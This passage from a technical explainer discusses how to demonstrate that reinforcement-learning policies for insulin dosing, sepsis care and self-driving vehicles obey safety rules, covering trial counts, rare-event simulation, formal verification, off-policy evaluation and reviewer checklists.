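Sometimes a rule never applies because the data lack the variables needed to check it. The stroke study, *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, had rules about drug allergies and about statins for patients with liver disease. Neither could be triggered, because the registry had no columns for those conditions. A count of zero recorded violations would have been accurate, but it wouldn't have shown whether the policy obeyed the rules.

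### How many trials a claim needs

If the true violation rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no violations in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still produce a clean result 5% of the time is:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 3,000 trials without a violation, the policy's true violation rate could still be as high as about 0.1%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about 3 million violation-free trials, and more if any violations occur.

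| Violations seen | Trials needed to show a rate below 0.1% | Trials needed to show a rate below one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 3.0 million |
| 1 | 4,700 | 4.7 million |
| 2 | 6,300 | 6.3 million |

Only trials in which the rule applies can show whether the policy obeys it. If one hospital stay in five includes a low glucose reading, a team has to simulate 15,000 stays to get 3,000 that test the insulin rule.

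Road deaths are too rare for this approach to be practical. American drivers have roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles, so showing that a policy is as safe as they are would take about 300 million miles without a fatal crash. *Driving to safety*, a 2016 study by Kalra and Paddock, concludes that demonstrating reliability in terms of deaths and injuries would take hundreds of millions of miles and sometimes hundreds of billions. Test fleets of the time would have needed decades or even centuries to drive that far.

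The trials also have to be independent. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes a set of 52 driving scenarios of which only 4 were distinct. The other 48 differed from those 4 only in objects that didn't affect how the car should drive. Passing 52 independent scenarios would rule out failure rates above 5.6%, but passing 4 rules out only rates above 53%. Similarly, 3,000 low readings from 30 patients may provide little more evidence than 30 trials if violations depend mostly on the patient.

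A developer who finds a violation and retrains the agent needs new trials for the next test. If the agent commits no violations in the same 3,000 trials, it may only have learned those trials.

### Making rare violations common in a simulator

Importance sampling reduces the number of trials by testing dangerous conditions more often than they occur and then correcting for it:

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i\,\frac{f(x_i)}{g(x_i)}$$

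Here *v* is 1 if run *i* breaks the rule and 0 otherwise, *f* is the probability of the run's conditions in real use, and *g* is their probability in the test. Suppose a sensor fault affects one real drive in 10,000, but half of 10,000 simulated drives include it. If 200 of the drives with the fault break the rule and no others do, each counts as 0.0002 of a violation, and the estimated rate is four in a million. Ordinary simulation would need 250,000 drives on average to produce one violation.

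This estimate depends on knowing how often the fault occurs. If the true figure is one drive in 1,000, the violation rate is ten times the estimate. The violation rate for drives without the fault is also uncertain. The test included about 5,000 of those, and even if none broke the rule, their true violation rate could be as high as 0.06%, or 600 in a million.

Subset simulation instead splits a rare event into stages. A one-in-a-million event might have six stages, each reached from the previous one a tenth of the time. With 1,000 runs per stage, a team needs about 6,000 runs instead of millions. The method needs a score for how close each run came to a violation, so it suits a shrinking gap between cars better than a camera that suddenly misses a pedestrian. Practitioners interviewed for *From Research to Practice* (2026) already use similar techniques, but they said a key limitation is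 the huge number of ways a traffic scene can vary.

*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) used these methods to find rare failures in a commercial self-driving truck system where ordinary random testing had found none. Estimating how often failures happen is harder than finding them, because common search methods usually cover only part of the failure space, as *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) points out.

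In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) estimate probabilities as low as one in a billion. They alter a model's weights to make an event more common, then correct the estimate for that change. They tested the method on more than 300 events whose probabilities they had also estimated independently. The method estimates risk from random variation in the agent's own actions, so risks from an unfamiliar road or a faulty sensor would need separate tests.

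### Proving that a policy cannot break a rule

Formal verification can prove that a policy obeys a rule in every state in a given set. For the insulin rule, a program could calculate upper and lower bounds on the score the network gives each dose across all states with a reading below 70. If the lower bound for no insulin is above the upper bound for every other dose, a policy that picks the highest-scoring dose can never break the rule in those states.

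The bounds are often too loose for this to work. Suppose the score for giving no insulin is between 1 and 3, and the score for giving 2 units is between 0.5 and 1.5. The proof fails because the ranges overlap, even if giving no insulin scores higher in every state.

Rules about outcomes are harder to verify. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) stresses that correctness then depends on how the policy and its surroundings affect each other over time, so checking the network alone is not enough. The program has to calculate every state the system could reach, and the calculated set becomes far too large as networks grow. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) puts the practical limit at hundreds of neurons, while the planners it studies have millions. It instead verifies a small controller that follows the large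 planner's path. Like a shield's guarantee, the proof holds only if the vehicle behaves as modelled.

### What patient records can and cannot show

To test a rule about actions, a hospital can run the policy on stored records, as the sepsis team did, and count how often it recommends something forbidden. In the stroke study, the learned policy violated clinical guidelines 6% of the time before a mask corrected it. These counts cover only situations that resulted from doctors' decisions.

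To judge outcomes, researchers use off-policy evaluation, which estimates how a new policy would do from records of decisions made by someone else. One common method gives each patient's record a weight:

$$w = \prod_t \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{doctor}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

A record gets a high weight if the doctor did what the new policy would do. If the new policy always picks a single treatment, one disagreement with the doctor reduces the record's weight to zero.

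Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, tested such methods on 19,275 sepsis patients, with an average of 13 decisions each. If doctors had a 50% chance of agreeing with the new policy at each decision, only one record in 8,192 would match it throughout, which leaves about two patients. The estimates varied too much to clearly separate the learned policy from random treatment or no treatment.

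The effective sample size measures this loss of data. In the stroke study it was 0.21%, or about 94 of 44,894 patients, far below the study's minimum of 10%. The researchers therefore used fitted Q-evaluation, which trains a second network to predict the policy's return. The policy's own Q estimates of the return were 5 to 131 times as large.

Off-policy evaluation can even favour a dangerous policy. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives the example of a policy that never treats critically ill patients. Doctors almost always treat them, so these patients' records get weights near zero, and most of the deaths barely affect the estimate. This is a realistic danger, because Gottesman and colleagues found that learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. The records had too few untreated patients to show that this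 was a bad idea.

### Filling in outcomes that nobody recorded

ICU-Sepsis, a public benchmark built from intensive care records, estimates a treatment's effect only if doctors gave it more than 20 times in a given state. This leaves 87% of state-treatment combinations without an estimate. By default, the benchmark gives a rare treatment the average effect of the common ones. Under a stricter setting, the patient dies after any rare treatment.

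Alif, Mustari and Afrin (2026), in *Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?*, compared the two settings:

| Policy | Survival if rare treatments are average | Survival if rare treatments are fatal |
|---|---|---|
| Random treatment | 78.0% | 0.8% |
| Doctors | 78.2% | 41.6% |
| Learned policy, any treatment allowed | 80.2% | 70.5% |
| Same method, common treatments only | 80.3% | 80.3% |

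The stricter figure is a lower bound whatever effect the rare treatments have. The default figure is an upper bound only if the rare treatments have no hidden benefit. Without that assumption, only 6.6% of the comparisons involving rare treatments had a winner that was certain. Alif and colleagues recommend reporting a range for each policy. Restricting a policy to common treatments removes the range, but it also keeps the policy from finding a better treatment that doctors seldom use.

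### Why values from different rewards cannot be compared

A penalty lowers the value of any policy that breaks the rule, even if the policy's behaviour stays the same. The AI Clinician's values before and after retraining were therefore not comparable.

The stroke study shows how much a result can depend on the reward. With a standard reward, the learned policy's estimated advantage over doctors was 0.0069. It rose to 0.0101 when the researchers added a penalty for early deterioration. When they then subtracted the outcome predicted from each patient's initial condition, the advantage fell to 0.0025, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

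In *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) trained policies on three rewards but scored them all on a fourth. They let the policies choose only in 19 types of situation where doctors had disagreed, which kept the effective sample size above 70%. All three policies scored better than the doctors, but two recommended no treatment for the patients with the most severe low blood pressure. Clinicians could spot this because they had only 19 recommendations to read.

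### How the spacing of records affects safety

Hospital staff take measurements and change doses at irregular times, but researchers usually average the records over fixed intervals before training. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) found that 43 of 50 healthcare studies had regularised their data in this or a similar way. Only three of the 50 had tested their system on patients in a prospective trial.

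The researchers first looked at 12,238 real intensive care patients receiving insulin. After a high glucose reading, staff who raised the dose typically did so within 14 minutes, so the reading and the response usually fell into the same interval. The standard method pairs each dose with readings from the interval before, which makes the high reading look like a result of the extra insulin. This happened to more than 70% of the pairs of high readings and dose increases. Averaging the readings in each interval also hides low ones. If a patient has readings of 60 and 100 in one interval, the average is 80, so a rule about readings below 70 doesn't apply.

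Frost and colleagues then ran a simulated trial with 30 virtual diabetes patients, keeping six for the final test. A competent but imperfect program acted as the clinician and changed doses at random intervals of ten minutes to two hours. Three algorithms learned from its records, either with the original timing or after resampling.

With the original timing, both reinforcement learning algorithms did better than the simulated clinician. With four-hour averages, all three algorithms did worse than the clinician, and up to 60% worse than with the original timing. Only agents trained on the original timing consistently increased the time in the target range and reduced the share of episodes that ended early because of extreme glucose.

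Fitted Q-evaluation did not reveal the problem. On the averaged records, it predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times better than the agents achieved, because it used the same distorted data as the training. It was reasonably accurate on the original records. The timing of decisions in the simulation did not depend on the patient's condition, so the effect may differ in a real hospital. Still, four-hour intervals are common in sepsis research, and the original AI Clinician used them.

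### Testing under changed conditions

A violation rate applies only to the system and conditions that produced it. In the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Jones (2025) quotes Lorenzo Strigini's point that inferring safety from accident-free driving assumes that neither the system nor its use changes. New hardware, a new hospital or another round of training can therefore invalidate the earlier rate.

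Policies can become much less safe in conditions they did not train on. In the blood pressure simulations by Wang and colleagues, policies with flexible timing kept pressure at a safe level 96% of the time when they had trained on the same patient's simulator, but only 54% when they had trained on the population model. In unfamiliar conditions, the walking policies from the learned simulator fell every time, and the collision rate of the driving model trained with 1% limits more than tripled.

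Faulty sensors can corrupt the test as well as the policy. If a glucose sensor reads 20% too high, a true value of 60 appears as 72. The policy gives insulin, the shield allows it and the log records no violation. A simulator can count violations using the true value instead. The truck study also looked for patterns of sensor noise common to its failures, so that engineers could reproduce them in other scenarios.

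Further training can change a network's behaviour in situations the new data didn't cover, so the team should retest every rule after each update, including those unrelated to the update.

### What a reviewer should demand

Regulators require some of this evidence. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration can approve a plan for future changes to a medical device, including how the maker will test them. The European Union's Medical Device Regulation requires makers to monitor their devices after sale. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 calls for safety principles under which self-driving vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and American rules require companies to report certain crashes. None of these general duties sets an acceptable violation rate for a particular dosing rule, so the reviewer has to ask for one separately.

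| What to ask for | Example for the insulin rule |
|---|---|
| The written rule, as the code checks it | No correction insulin when the reading is below 70 mg/dL |
| Known exceptions | The rule does not cover basal insulin |
| The limit, set before testing | The test must rule out a rate above 0.1% at 95% confidence |
| Violations and opportunities | No violations in 3,000 low readings, each from a different patient |
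| Results by subgroup | Separate counts for patients with kidney failure |
| Results with the shield off | How often the policy proposed a forbidden dose |
| Results under changed conditions | Separate counts for a new hospital and a sensor that reads too high |
| A monitoring plan | Who counts violations, how often, and who can switch the system off |

No finite number of trials can show that a violation rate is exactly zero, so the experts who wrote the rule should decide beforehand how low a rate the test has to demonstrate.

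Subgroups often need extra trials. If 60 of the 3,000 patients have kidney failure, finding no violations among them rules out only violation rates above about 5% for that subgroup.

Testing the policy with the shield off shows how much the system depends on the shield. Suppose the policy proposes a forbidden dose at 6% of low readings, and the shield fails once in 1,000 times. If the two failures are independent, a patient gets a forbidden dose at six in 100,000 low readings. If the policy and the shield rely on the same faulty sensor, the rate could be far higher.

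After release, the hospital can compare violations with the agreed limit. At a rate of 0.1%, a hospital with 500 low readings a month should expect one violation every two months. Three or more in a single month would happen by chance in about 1.4% of months, or roughly once every six years, so that many would be a reason to suspend the system and investigate.
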